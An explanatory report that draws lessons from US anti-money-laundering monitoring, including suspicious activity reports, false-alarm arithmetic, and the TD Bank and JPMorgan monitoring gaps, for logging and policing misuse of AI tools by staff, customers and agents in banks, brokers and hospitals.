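# Lessons from anti-money-laundering monitoring for policing AI use in regulated industries

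## What money-laundering monitoring and AI use monitoring do

Financial firms use anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring, a set of automated and human checks, to look for transactions that may hide the proceeds of crime. AI use monitoring is newer. To find AI misuse, a firm logs and checks how staff, customers or software agents use AI systems. AI misuse means any use that breaks the law, the firm's rules or the supplier's terms, such as leaking client data or preparing a fraud.

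*Tracking Financial Crime Through Code and Law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025), a review of 33 studies, describes payment monitoring as a filter in which software flags possible trouble based on limited data and human analysts have to judge whether the trouble is real. The same description would fit the monitoring of AI use. Banks have run such filters for decades, under a detailed legal duty and with government examiners reading their files. Firms that monitor AI use have little history of their own to learn from, so the banks' record is worth examining in detail.

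### Money laundering and the duty to look for it

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces the AML rules, describes money laundering in *What is money laundering?* as disguising assets so that criminals can use them without anyone detecting the crime behind them. Laundering is usually described in three stages, as in *What is money laundering?*, a guide by the law firm Willkie. If a drug dealer has $200,000 in small notes, placement gets the notes into the financial system, perhaps as the supposed takings of a car wash. Layering moves the money through so many accounts and companies that it becomes hard to trace. Integration returns it to the dealer in an apparently legitimate form, such as a business loan. Each step can look like ordinary business to the bank that carries it out.

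In the United States the duty to look for such money comes from the Bank Secrecy Act. The name misleads, since the Act is mostly about disclosure. Under it every bank must run an AML programme with five parts, which the industry calls pillars. They appear in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), a settlement with Bank of America:

1. policies, procedures and controls that keep the bank in compliance;
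2. independent testing;
3. a named person, or several, in charge of compliance from day to day;
4. continuing training for the staff who need it;
5. customer due diligence in proportion to risk: understanding what each customer relationship is for, building a risk profile from that, and watching for suspicious transactions.

Monitoring is therefore legally part of the duty to understand the customer. Much of that duty is commonly called "know your customer" (KYC), which means checking who a customer is and what activity to expect from them.

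In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to shorten this list to four parts by moving customer due diligence under the first. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), this would reorganise the list without changing the substance of the due diligence duty. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from late October, still describes the agencies' programme rules as proposals. In November FinCEN also proposed revising the due diligence requirements themselves, and the FDIC (2026), the federal deposit insurer, welcomed the proposal.

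What the programme produces is the suspicious activity report (SAR), the confidential report a US financial firm must file when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect certain crimes. For banks, the regulation in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* covers completed and attempted transactions that come to at least $5,000, singly or added together, if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

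- the money comes from crime, or the transaction is an attempt to disguise such money;
- someone has arranged the transaction to get round the Bank Secrecy Act's own requirements;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or does not fit the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The last of these probably explains most about how banks build their monitoring, because a bank can rarely see a crime but can see when a payment does not fit the customer. The $5,000 figure may not last, because Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported that Treasury officials may raise the reporting thresholds.

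A bank generally has 30 calendar days from "initial detection" to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Under FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners work from, this period starts only when a reviewer has looked at the transaction and found it suspicious, not when a computer flags it. The manual allows a "reasonable period of time" for that review but doesn't specify a number of days, so an alert can wait in a queue for weeks before the 30 days begin.

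Nobody at the bank may tell the people involved that a report exists, and the law protects the bank and its staff from liability for filing one. The secrecy rule is narrower than many banks assumed. According to Morrison Foerster, the agencies said in a joint statement in September 2026 that banks may still discuss the underlying facts with a customer, for example by asking where some money came from.

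Britain and the European Union also have firms report on suspicion, but without the $5,000 minimum. UK firms in the regulated sector report to the UK Financial Intelligence Unit, which is part of the National Crime Agency, according to AAT Comment's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) annual report* (2026). They can also request a "defence against money laundering", which in effect clears them to go ahead with a transaction they have doubts about. The US rule has no such step. IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) gives totals of 866,616 SARs and 57,666 defence requests for 2024-25. Each EU member state has its own financial intelligence unit, and EU law calls for prompt reports.

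The US deadline is long by international standards. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) compared the reporting rules of 24 jurisdictions, including eight EU members and the UK. A quarter required reports immediately, and 38% required them "promptly" or used similar wording. About a third set a fixed deadline, ranging from three days in Australia and Russia to 30 in the United States, Canada and Mexico.

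### One payment, from the counter to the police

Suppose the owner of a small flower shop deposits $3,400 in cash, her ninth deposit of that size in twelve days. When she opened the account, she told the bank to expect about $9,000 a month in cash. The example is invented, but the payment follows the usual path at a large bank.

**Data capture.** That night the bank's payment system sends the day's transactions to the monitoring platform. Most banks send this data in daily, weekly or monthly batches. Redhead found that only a small but growing number of firms check payments in real time. The money has therefore usually moved before the platform processes the record. The record includes the amount, date and account, but not where the cash came from.

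**Detection rule.** The platform adds up each customer's cash. One filter that FFIEC gives as a useful example looks for deposits of around $3,000 that reach $30,000 over 15 days. The florist's ninth deposit takes her total from $27,200 to $30,600, and the rule fires. Such rules exist because US banks must report any customer's cash dealings of more than $10,000 in a day, and breaking up cash to avoid that report, known as structuring, is itself illegal. A behavioural system would flag the same florist by comparing her deposits with the $9,000 a month she told the bank to expect, or with what other florists pay in.

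**Alert.** The result is an alert, a flag that a reviewer or another program must decide on. The bank does not yet suspect anyone. FinCEN (2025) and the federal banking agencies have stated that cash amounts near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank also needs some reason to think the customer is trying to avoid the report banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000.

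**Score.** At some banks, a model then scores the alerts so that a person sees the worrying ones sooner. Redhead lists this kind of triage among the ways banks were using automation and machine learning. The florist's score might go up because her deposits are all identical, and down because she has banked there for ten years without trouble. Whether anyone opens her file soon, or at all, can depend on a threshold, the score or amount above which an item becomes an alert or a case.

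**Analyst.** The biggest banks have three levels of reviewer. Level 1 reviewers clear the obvious false alarms. Level 2 reviewers assess whether there are real grounds for concern, and may contact the customer or another bank. Level 3 reviewers, normally the most experienced, investigate further with better tools. The florist's alert passes Level 1 because nothing in her file explains the cash. A Level 2 analyst notices that the day after each deposit, almost the same sum goes to a freight company with no visible connection to flowers.

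**Decision.** Level 3 reviewers can close the case, ask the due diligence team to review the customer again, or recommend a report. A designated person or a committee makes the final decision. If the analyst had found a run of June weddings and a freight company that ships tulips, the case would have been closed, even with the same nine deposits.

The bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) describing what it saw and why that was odd. Tuesday's $3,400 deposit was under the $5,000 reporting minimum, but the nine deposits together are far over it. The bank keeps the report and its supporting documents for five years. It may also keep the florist as a customer, and police sometimes ask it in writing to do so.

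**Possible police use.** An investigator may find the report next week, in three years while looking into the freight company, or never. Redhead found that banks get little feedback on the reports they file, so the bank may not learn whether its report was used. The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* found that suspicious activity reports helped to deny criminals £230.4 million of assets in the year ending 2023, 36% of the value denied that year. This total doesn't show how much any single report contributed.

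### Three kinds of AI use monitoring

AI use monitoring can follow the same path from log to decision. But three parties do it, and the evidence from money-laundering monitoring applies to some of them better than others. The examples below are invented. The comparisons are inferred from how firms buy and run AI systems, not from measurements of performance.

In **staff monitoring**, a regulated firm watches what its employees type into AI systems and which files they upload. Suppose a private banker, late with a quarterly letter, pastes the names and balances of 200 clients into a public chatbot from a work laptop. The banker means no harm, but this is still misuse because client data has left the bank against its rules. Software that scans outgoing text for account numbers could raise an alert, and someone in compliance or IT security would read it.

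The AML comparison is weakest here because transaction monitoring covers customers, not staff. Redhead's study excludes staff surveillance as a separate control. An employer knows an employee's job, clients and working hours, far more than a bank knows about most account holders. It can also retrain or discipline an employee, whereas a bank can mostly only report a customer. A serious enough case of AI misuse by a bank employee could still be reported to FinCEN, because US banks must file a SAR on criminal abuse by insiders whatever the amount, according to FFIEC.

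**Deployment monitoring** covers the AI tools and agents that a firm has put into service itself, and the customers who use them. (An agent is an AI program that can carry out tasks, such as booking appointments or sending messages, as well as answer questions.) For example, a hospital might offer patients an assistant that books appointments, shows them their records and requests repeat prescriptions. Someone could log in with an elderly aunt's password, ask for a list of her medicines, and have the assistant request an early refill of a strong painkiller at a pharmacy across town. If the hospital keeps proper logs, it will have a record of the whole conversation and every action the assistant took.

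The hospital's position is the closest match to a bank's, because it has a named account, a history, and some idea of what a patient of that age and condition normally requests. Agents add a difficulty that payments mostly lack, because an improper action may come from the user's instruction, text the agent read along the way, or the agent's own error. A reviewer needs a log good enough to tell these apart.

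In **supplier monitoring**, the company that provides an AI model monitors the businesses that buy access to it. For example, a stockbroker might buy access for drafting research notes, and a trader there might use it to write 400 posts in the voices of excited private investors, all about a thinly traded share that the trading desk owns. The supplier can see the unusual requests but doesn't know what the desk owns. The broker does, but it never sees the posts unless it keeps its own record of prompts.

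Banks have long experience of a similar arrangement in correspondent banking, where a bank holds an account for a foreign bank and handles payments for that bank's customers, whom it has never met. Under the rules set out in FinCEN's order, the US bank must consider the foreign bank's business and markets, the purpose and expected activity of the account, how well the foreign bank's home country supervises it, and what is known of its AML record. The US bank must then review the account periodically to see whether the activity matches what was expected. An AI supplier could ask a broker or a hospital nearly the same questions, and would depend just as much on the answers.

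All three kinds differ from banks' monitoring in their legal basis and timing. Banks monitor under the Bank Secrecy Act, but no single law governs AI use monitoring. Privacy law, record-keeping rules and contracts each cover part of it. Redhead points out that the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets AML standards, requires firms to report suspicious transactions but does not require firms to stop them. An AI system can refuse a request before anything has happened, so its monitoring can prevent harm as well as record it.

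A payment record contains a few fields, while an AI prompt is written in the user's own words. A prompt can therefore reveal intent in a way that a record of $3,400 in cash can't, but it can also include private details such as a patient's diagnosis or a client's divorce. This extra detail should make the analyst's work easier, but it should also make rules harder to write, because a threshold such as "more than $30,000 in 15 days" has no obvious equivalent for prose.

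Under the Task Force's standard, firms check whether transactions are consistent with what they know of the customer. In Redhead's sample, 79% of jurisdictions had written that test into their rules, while only 21% told firms to look for suspicious or unusual activity as such. The test needs a baseline, so a hospital that has never written down what it expects a ward clerk to use AI for could not apply it to the clerk's prompts.

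### Counting errors

People who discuss monitoring use four numbers and regularly confuse two of them. Suppose a bank monitors 10,000 payments, 50 of them truly bad, and its rules flag 400. (These counts are invented as well.)

| | Truly bad | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,590 | 9,600 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

- The **base rate** is how common truly bad items are among everything monitored: 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%.
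- The **detection rate** is the share of truly bad items that the detector flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of innocent items that it flags: 360 of 9,950, or 3.6%.
- The **false-alarm share** is the share of alerts that review clears: 360 of 400, or 90%, if the reviewers make no mistakes.

The AML industry often calls the last of these its "false positive rate", and Redhead defines the term that way when he reports industry figures of roughly 70% to 95%. A software engineer usually means the 3.6%. Because bad items are rare, both figures could describe the same detector, but someone who compared an AI vendor's 3.6% with a bank's 90% might conclude that the vendor's detector was 25 times better.

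Banks quote the false-alarm share partly because they can calculate it from just the alerts and the reviewers' decisions. The other three numbers depend on the truth about all 10,000 payments, including the 9,600 that nobody reviewed. A bank can get some idea of what it is missing by reviewing a sample of items that fell under the threshold, which is called below-threshold testing.

Even the false-alarm share, which the bank can count, is accurate only if the reviewers are right. Suppose they wrongly clear five of the 40 bad payments. The recorded false-alarm share rises from 90% to 91%, and the share of bad payments that end in a report falls from 80% to 70%. The bank's statistics would show the first change but not the second, because the bank would record the five mistakes as false alarms.

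An alert closed without a report shows only that the reviewer, with the information and time available, did not find enough to report; it does not prove innocence. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment", and tells examiners not to criticise a bank that followed its procedures and decided against filing, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. FinCEN and the banking agencies confirmed in 2025 that banks have no duty to document a decision not to file, which leaves anyone who later wants to recheck closed alerts with less information.

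A filed report is not proof of crime either. Banks file when they suspect a crime or have reason to, and under the examiners' manual they do not have to investigate or confirm the underlying offence, which is law enforcement's job. Yet the industry treats its other popular statistic, the share of alerts that become reports, as an estimate of how many alerts were correct. Redhead puts that share at 2% to 10%, but strictly it measures how often banks report.

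AI use monitoring has the same problem. When a supplier suspends a customer's account, or a hospital's reviewer marks a conversation as harmless, the file records a judgment. Any error rate calculated by treating these judgments as correct will reflect any mistakes in them.

### The stages side by side

The AML column below describes established practice. The two AI columns are inferences from how such systems work.

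| Stage | AML monitoring | AI use monitoring | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data capture | Payments, cash and customer files, mostly in batches | Prompts, uploads, answers and agents' actions | AI logs hold people's own words |
| Detection rule | Amounts, patterns, departures from expected activity | Searches for client or patient data, programs that sort text by topic, unusual volume | Meaning is harder to put into a rule than an amount |
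| Alert and threshold | An item over a set line becomes an alert | An item over a set line becomes an alert, or the system refuses the request | AI systems can act before the harm |
| Score | A model ranks alerts by risk | A second AI model reads the flagged exchange and ranks it | The scorer may share the weaknesses of the system it checks |
| Human review and decision | Up to three levels of analysts close, refer or recommend a report | Compliance, security or supplier staff close, warn or restrict | Employers have more power over staff than banks have over customers |
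| Report and later use | SAR to FinCEN or a foreign equivalent, then possible police use | Internal record, notice to the business customer, or a report where some other law requires one | No single authority collects the reports |
| Identity and expected use | KYC checks and a customer risk profile | Staff logins, customer accounts, supplier's checks on businesses | Suppliers often cannot see the end user |
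| Penalty | Regulators penalise banks for weak monitoring | Firms discipline staff, suppliers cut off customers, regulators apply existing law | AML law punishes poor monitoring as such |

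## Activity that monitoring systems do not see

A detection rule works only on the records that reach it. The florist's nine deposits raised an alert because her bank sent all of them to its monitoring platform. In some of the worst failures on record, the bank's platform never received the activity, so it raised no alert for anyone to review.

### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay four federal agencies a total of $3.1 billion (ABA Banking Journal, *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations*, 2024). As part of the plea, TD agreed to the account of the facts in the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*. FinCEN published a longer account in its order, but TD neither admitted nor denied the parts that go beyond the plea.

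TD began restricting what its monitoring software screened as early as 2008. From about 2011 it did not monitor any domestic payments over the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the US network that carries wages, bills and many app payments. It also left out most cheques, transfers between accounts at TD and many other transaction types. The software relied on transaction codes, so a payment without one could not trigger a rule. According to FinCEN, the software lacked the codes needed to monitor 98% of domestic ACH payments.

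Press accounts of the case usually quote two figures for TD Bank's unmonitored activity, 92% of transactions and $18.3 trillion. Both are correct, but they measure different things, and the summary in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* combines them. The 92% is a share of the number of transactions between January 2018 and April 2024, and represents more than 14.6 billion transactions. The $18.3 trillion is 74% of the total value. These figures imply that the average unmonitored transaction was about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000. TD was screening the larger payments, which is a defensible way to start but not enough on its own.

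The $18.3 trillion is not an estimate of dirty money either. The three laundering networks in the case moved about $671 million through TD, less than 0.004% of that sum. Much of it arrived as cash, which TD had not excluded from monitoring. The system missed the cash because in about 2011 TD switched off several scenarios (the industry's word for detection rules) that covered large cash activity by businesses. TD meant to recalibrate them and switch them back on, but didn't do so until late 2022. Branch staff could see the deposits being made. In August 2020 one store manager emailed another about a customer who was depositing enormous amounts of cash: "You guys really need to shut this down LOL."

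A monitoring system can include a transaction type without monitoring it effectively. TD launched Zelle, a service for paying other people by phone, in April 2017 and began screening it about three years later. It used two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which flagged personal accounts that took in about $10,000 or sent out about $9,000 within five days. But TD capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 over 30 days, so a customer would have had to use nearly all of that limit within five days to come close to either threshold. TD expected these scenarios to produce fewer than ten alerts a month. In July 2021 its executives nonetheless told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, that TD was carrying out "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

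TD's AML staff proposed a scenario for monitoring ACH transactions in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it. Another employee raised the gaps in ACH and cheque monitoring in 2019 and again in 2020, without success. TD blamed old technology, with some justification. A software upgrade due in October 2017 was not finished until December 2019, and TD then decided to look for a new system. It froze changes to its scenarios during the upgrade and again during the move to the new system, which only began to come into service in August 2024.

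FinCEN identifies underinvestment as the root cause, and the evidence is strong. TD's executives followed what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not supposed to grow. The bank spent less on its US AML programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In late 2021, AML managers described new monitoring scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required.

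A new scenario also has running costs, because staff have to read the alerts. When TD's managers considered updating the list of high-risk countries in their scenarios, they approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". A later review found that adding every high-risk country to the cash machine scenarios would raise monthly alerts by more than 250%. Prosecutors had penalised U.S. Bank in 2018 for matching the number of alerts to its staff numbers, but a bank saves even more money by leaving data out of monitoring altogether.

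The two official accounts differ slightly on how long the freeze lasted. According to the Justice Department, TD added no new scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, but a footnote in FinCEN's order reports that it added a dozen between 2013 and 2015. Both could be true if nearly all of the dozen date from 2013. Either way, TD went at least six years without adding a scenario.

TD's internal reports made the gap harder to find. A coverage assessment in 2017 correctly recorded "no active ACH monitoring" for domestic payments. Later assessments listed ACH as covered because the system screened international ACH payments, a small part of the total. Nobody traced real transactions through the system to check. The scale became obvious in 2023, when TD compared the old system with its replacement. One internal presentation put the difference at $220 billion of transactions a month. TD's executives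 still did not tell its regulators, and according to FinCEN the bank began to deal with the risk only after a regulator found out.

FinCEN also describes a supposed heating and air-conditioning company that had told TD its sales were at most $500,000 a year. In nine months the company moved more than $3.5 million in over 1,000 app payments, along with cheques, withdrawals and ACH transfers, and it bought hundreds of airline tickets to high-risk countries. FinCEN saw clear signs of human trafficking. TD could have compared the expected activity it had on file with the actual transactions in its ledgers, but it filed a report late, after law enforcement prompted it.

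### JPMorgan's trading venues

TD's AML staff knew about the gaps in their monitoring, but JPMorgan says its staff did not know about theirs until June 2021, when the bank was connecting a new exchange. The JPMorgan case concerns trade surveillance, which looks for market manipulation rather than laundering, but the data problem is the same. The bank found gaps on at least 30 trading venues, some going back to 2014 or earlier. On one US exchange, its surveillance had missed more than 99% of order messages over about seven years, according to *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2024), a settlement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. Most of those messages came from three algorithmic trading firms that reached the exchange through JPMorgan.

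JPMorgan had failed to configure some of its data feeds properly, so data from an exchange was not reaching its surveillance system. The bank's quarterly check on whether its surveillance systems were taking in complete data might well have caught the problem, but the bank exempted feeds that came directly from an exchange. It considered an exchange a "golden source" whose data needed no testing, though even perfect data can fail to reach the surveillance system.

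In September 2020, nine months before the discovery, JPMorgan settled a case about spoofing (placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders). As part of that settlement, it told the CFTC that its systems covered more than 40 futures and options exchanges. If JPMorgan was unaware of the gaps, it gave its regulator a false impression in good faith, which should worry anyone who relies on a firm's own description of its coverage.

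The OCC's *Consent Order* fined JPMorgan $250 million in March 2024, and the Federal Reserve added $98.2 million, a figure given in a CFTC statement. The CFTC imposed a $200 million penalty in May but credited JPMorgan for half of it, bringing the total to about $448 million. The OCC has since ended its separate order on trade surveillance, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Clears JPMorgan Chase After Trade Surveillance Program Upgrade*.

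### Messages on unapproved apps

Employees can also move activity to places their firm cannot monitor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires US brokers to keep their business communications, but a firm cannot archive a text that an employee sends about work from a personal phone. The SEC charged more than 100 firms over such "off-channel" messages and fined them $2.2 billion, according to Gibson Dunn's summary of a letter from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body.

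In these cases, firms were punished for failing to keep records of messages, whatever the messages contained, and the industry objects to this. In *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), ICI, the investment funds' trade body, calls the penalties on asset managers "vastly disproportionate". SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* asks for a narrower definition of what firms must keep, and for safe harbours. Under one safe harbour, losing a particular item would not by itself create a presumption that a firm's whole programme was unreasonable. SIFMA also objects to the burden of retention in *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements*, where it complains of "vast quantities of low-value data".

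Most texts about work are probably routine, so the industry has a point about proportion, but a firm with no archive can't show that its texts were routine. The rules may loosen anyway. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had two record-keeping proposals on its October agenda, one of them meant to clarify or remove the vague "business as such" test for what brokers must keep.

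Off-channel messaging is the closest of the three precedents to unapproved use of AI. Even if a firm gives its staff a licensed, logged chatbot, an employee can still open a personal account on a phone because it is quicker or has a better model. This is an inference from the texting cases, not a measurement. A firm's logs can't measure unapproved use because they don't record it. Survey results depend on people admitting that they broke a rule and knowing which tools their employer has approved. The fines do show that a rule against unrecorded channels, even one backed by law, failed to keep staff off them at more than 100 firms.

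AI conversations may be harder to recover than text messages. The recipient of a text is often a client or colleague who still has a copy. With a chatbot, only the supplier holds another copy, and it has no particular reason to know that the account belongs to someone who works at a bank.

### What a log of AI use has to hold

Even for approved tools, a log is useful only if a reviewer can reconstruct what happened from it. Suppose an adviser at a wealth manager attaches a document and types "tidy this up and send it to the team". The prompt alone is harmless, so whether this was AI misuse depends on what the attachment contained and who received the email.

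| Field | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| User | Who gave the instruction, and whether it was a person or a program |
| Prompt | What the user asked for |
| Files | Whether "this" was a lunch menu or 200 clients' balances |
| Output | What the AI system wrote, and whether it was wrong |
| Tool actions | Whether an email went out, and to whom |
| Model version | Whether a fault belongs to a model that the supplier has since replaced |

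When employees use personal accounts, the firm gets none of these fields. AI inside other companies' software is harder to notice, because a vendor can add it to a product the firm approved years ago. The firm may then log who opened the program but not what they asked the AI. Similarly, TD put Zelle, a new product, under controls designed for an old one.

If an AI agent works under a claims handler's login, the log's user field lists the handler for all 3,000 record searches, and a reviewer can't tell which ones a person made. *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) reports that the bank BNY avoids this by giving each of its 134 "digital employees" its own login and a human manager. Agents also produce far more activity than people do, so a broken feed from a busy agent could hide most of a firm's AI use while every human user's record looked complete. At JPMorgan, the missing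 order messages likewise came mostly from automated traders.

### The Veterans Affairs audit

The best official evidence on how AI use is recorded in health care comes from *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the US Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG). Inspectors interviewed leaders and examined internal documents between October 2025 and February 2026. They were studying patient safety rather than AI misuse, but protecting patients and detecting misuse both depend on being able to find what the AI did.

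VA gives its staff two general chat tools that they may use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. VA could not measure how widely staff used them for clinical work, so the inspectors relied on indirect signs, such as the 10,997 people active over 90 days on an internal discussion site about AI. They also found 135 prompts on an app where staff shared them. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. Staff chose which prompts to share, so the proportions may not match actual use.

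VA also could not identify which medical records AI had helped to write. The inspectors searched its system for reporting errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI.

That zero is hard to believe as a count of AI errors. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical text in which 1.5% of sentences contained invented information, and 44% of those inventions might have affected diagnosis or treatment. The study did not test VA's tools, so its rates don't apply directly to them. But VA's reporting form had no category for AI as a cause, and a patient safety manager might classify a case by what happened to the patient without mentioning the chat tool. TD's software similarly lacked codes for ACH payments, and neither organization's statistics showed a problem.

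VA already had stronger safeguards for a separate tool it was piloting, which listens to appointments and drafts the notes. It classed that tool as high-impact, which triggered testing before use and continuing monitoring. Many of the shared chat prompts did much the same job without those safeguards, because VA's AI leaders saw the chat tools as similar to a search engine. The inspectors called this analogy flawed because a chat tool, unlike a search engine, writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

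In a preliminary advisory in January, VA OIG (2026) had already warned that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. VA accepted the recommendations, one only in principle, and aims to complete them by April 2027. It also plans to add an AI category to the error-reporting system.

### Who has to keep the logs

Brokers may also have to keep prompts, depending on whether regulators treat them like messages to colleagues, which have historically counted as records, or like internet searches, which have not. SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 cover business communications, and firms generally have to keep most business records for at least three years. Saurack writes that, as of July 2026, neither the SEC nor the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, had settled how to treat prompts. In the meantime,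 lawyers are telling firms to treat prompts and outputs as records.

FINRA came closest to an answer in the *GenAI* chapter of its December 2025 annual oversight report. The chapter suggests storing prompt and output logs, tracking which model version was used and when, and having people check the output. It also raises the question of how to track agents' actions, and warns that long chains of steps are hard to audit. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that this is much more specific than the previous year's text. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025) concludes that FINRA accepts that generative AI is here to stay.

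FINRA lists the logs among things that firms "may want to consider", and none of this is a new rule. Its existing rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping apply to AI, so a broker that keeps no logs is taking a real risk, even though FINRA has not explicitly told it to keep them.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that score people's credit, to be able to record events automatically, and firms that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest. This logging duty covers only high-risk systems, so it would do little to detect an employee who pastes client data into an ordinary chatbot.

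### Whether having few suppliers makes capture easier

A hopeful reply is that AI use should be easier to capture than money. Cash passes from hand to hand, and payments run through thousands of banks. But a handful of companies supply most of the AI used at work, and every request to their systems passes through their servers. A regulator or employer would only have to ask those companies for the logs.

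The reply is largely right for approved tools on a company account. The supplier can tie each request to a named employee and deliver the record in a standard form, which gives the firm more information than a bank gets from a cash deposit. A firm that moves its staff onto these accounts probably closes the biggest gap it can close cheaply.

But a firm can hold records without monitoring them, as both banks found. TD had processed all 14.6 billion unmonitored transactions itself. JPMorgan's exchange was a single source for all of its own order data, and the bank still missed more than 99% of the messages. Having the data in one place helps only if the firm connects the feed to its monitoring system, and may lead the firm to trust that feed without testing it.

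A supplier also cannot see who employs the person using an account. An employee's personal subscription looks like any other customer's, and the employer has no obvious right to see its contents. When the AI is built into a vendor's product, the supplier's customer is the vendor. A model that a firm or vendor downloads and runs on its own machines may send no data to the original developer.

A gap in AI records may also be permanent. A bank has to record payments to know its customers' balances, so even unmonitored transactions are recorded. FinCEN could therefore require TD to go back through its old data and file the suspicious activity reports it had missed. A chatbot works just as well when its conversations aren't saved, and if neither the firm nor the supplier has saved them, nobody can go back and review them.

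Firms can at least test whether they are logging all use of the AI systems they control. Suppliers often charge by usage, so a firm could compare its bill with its own logs every quarter and investigate any usage missing from the logs. JPMorgan exempted its exchange feeds from a similar check. The comparison would expose a broken feed within months, but it would not detect AI use on employees' personal phones.

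## Detection rules and the arithmetic of false alarms

Once a payment or a prompt reaches the monitoring platform, a detection rule determines whether it becomes an alert. Most AML rules combine a customer group, a behaviour, an amount and a time window. A rule against structuring might read like this, with invented thresholds:

> If a customer in the group "small shops and restaurants" deposits cash on at least four different days within any 14 days, and each deposit is between $8,000 and $10,000, raise one alert on that customer.

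The upper limit comes from the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold. The other numbers are guesses about how people behave when they want to avoid a report. If the bank reduced the lower limit from $8,000 to $5,000, the rule would catch more structuring but also flag many more legitimate restaurants. The rule flags customers rather than individual deposits because a single deposit of $9,400 is very weak evidence of structuring.

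The US examiners' manual leaves such numbers to the bank. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* says a bank's risk profile should dictate how sophisticated its monitoring is. Another passage of the manual, quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Automated BSA/AML Monitoring System Red Flags*, says rules should be based on what is "reasonable and expected for each type of account". The choice of customer group therefore matters a good deal, because taking $9,000 in cash on a Saturday is ordinary for a busy restaurant but very unusual for a dentist.

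Many banks start with the rules that come with the software they buy. *Global AML Insight Series* (2010), a survey of just over 50 large institutions by Ernst & Young and ACAMS, the AML specialists' professional association, found that 96% used rules but only 12% thought a bought system worked well off the shelf. Yet a software specialist told Redhead about regularly visiting mid-sized firms that had never changed the factory settings. At firms that do retune, the technical work can take less than a month, but getting the changes approved can take two or three. Customers' habits can change faster than that. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some firms' cash rules fired far less often, while unusual digital activity increased.

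Redhead thinks that comparing customers with a baseline is easier than looking for a criminal pattern, because banks know their customers better than they know how launderers work. Institutions in the ACAMS survey rated comparison with a customer's own past behaviour among the most effective techniques, but comparison with a fixed statement of expected behaviour among the least effective. Fixed statements probably rated poorly because what a customer tells the bank on opening an account soon goes out of date. If the same holds for AI use, a ward clerk's last three months of prompts would be a better baseline than the clerk's job description, though nobody appears to have tested this.

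### Innocent people who match the rule

Suppose a baker takes about $9,300 in cash every half week and deposits it on Mondays and Thursdays. Within two weeks she sets off the structuring rule. But her insurer may cover only $10,000 in the till, which would give her a good reason to deposit the cash before it reaches that amount.

Whether a deposit legally counts as structuring depends on its purpose. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) defines structuring as cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, made for the purpose of evading the cash report. A detection rule can test the amounts and dates but not the purpose.

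The best evidence on whom such patterns catch is TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The IRS had been seizing bank accounts mainly because of patterns in cash transactions. The auditors randomly sampled cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 and could judge the source of the money in 278 of them. In 252 of those 278 cases (91%), they found no sign of a criminal source or of any illegal activity apart from the alleged structuring.

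Most of the 252 were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants, petrol stations and shops. In interviews, owners mentioned insurance limits, bank fees, fear of robbery and the nuisance of filling in forms. Some had followed advice from a friend or from someone at the bank. The auditors also found transactions above $10,000 in 68 of 235 seizure files, so those owners can't have been avoiding the report consistently.

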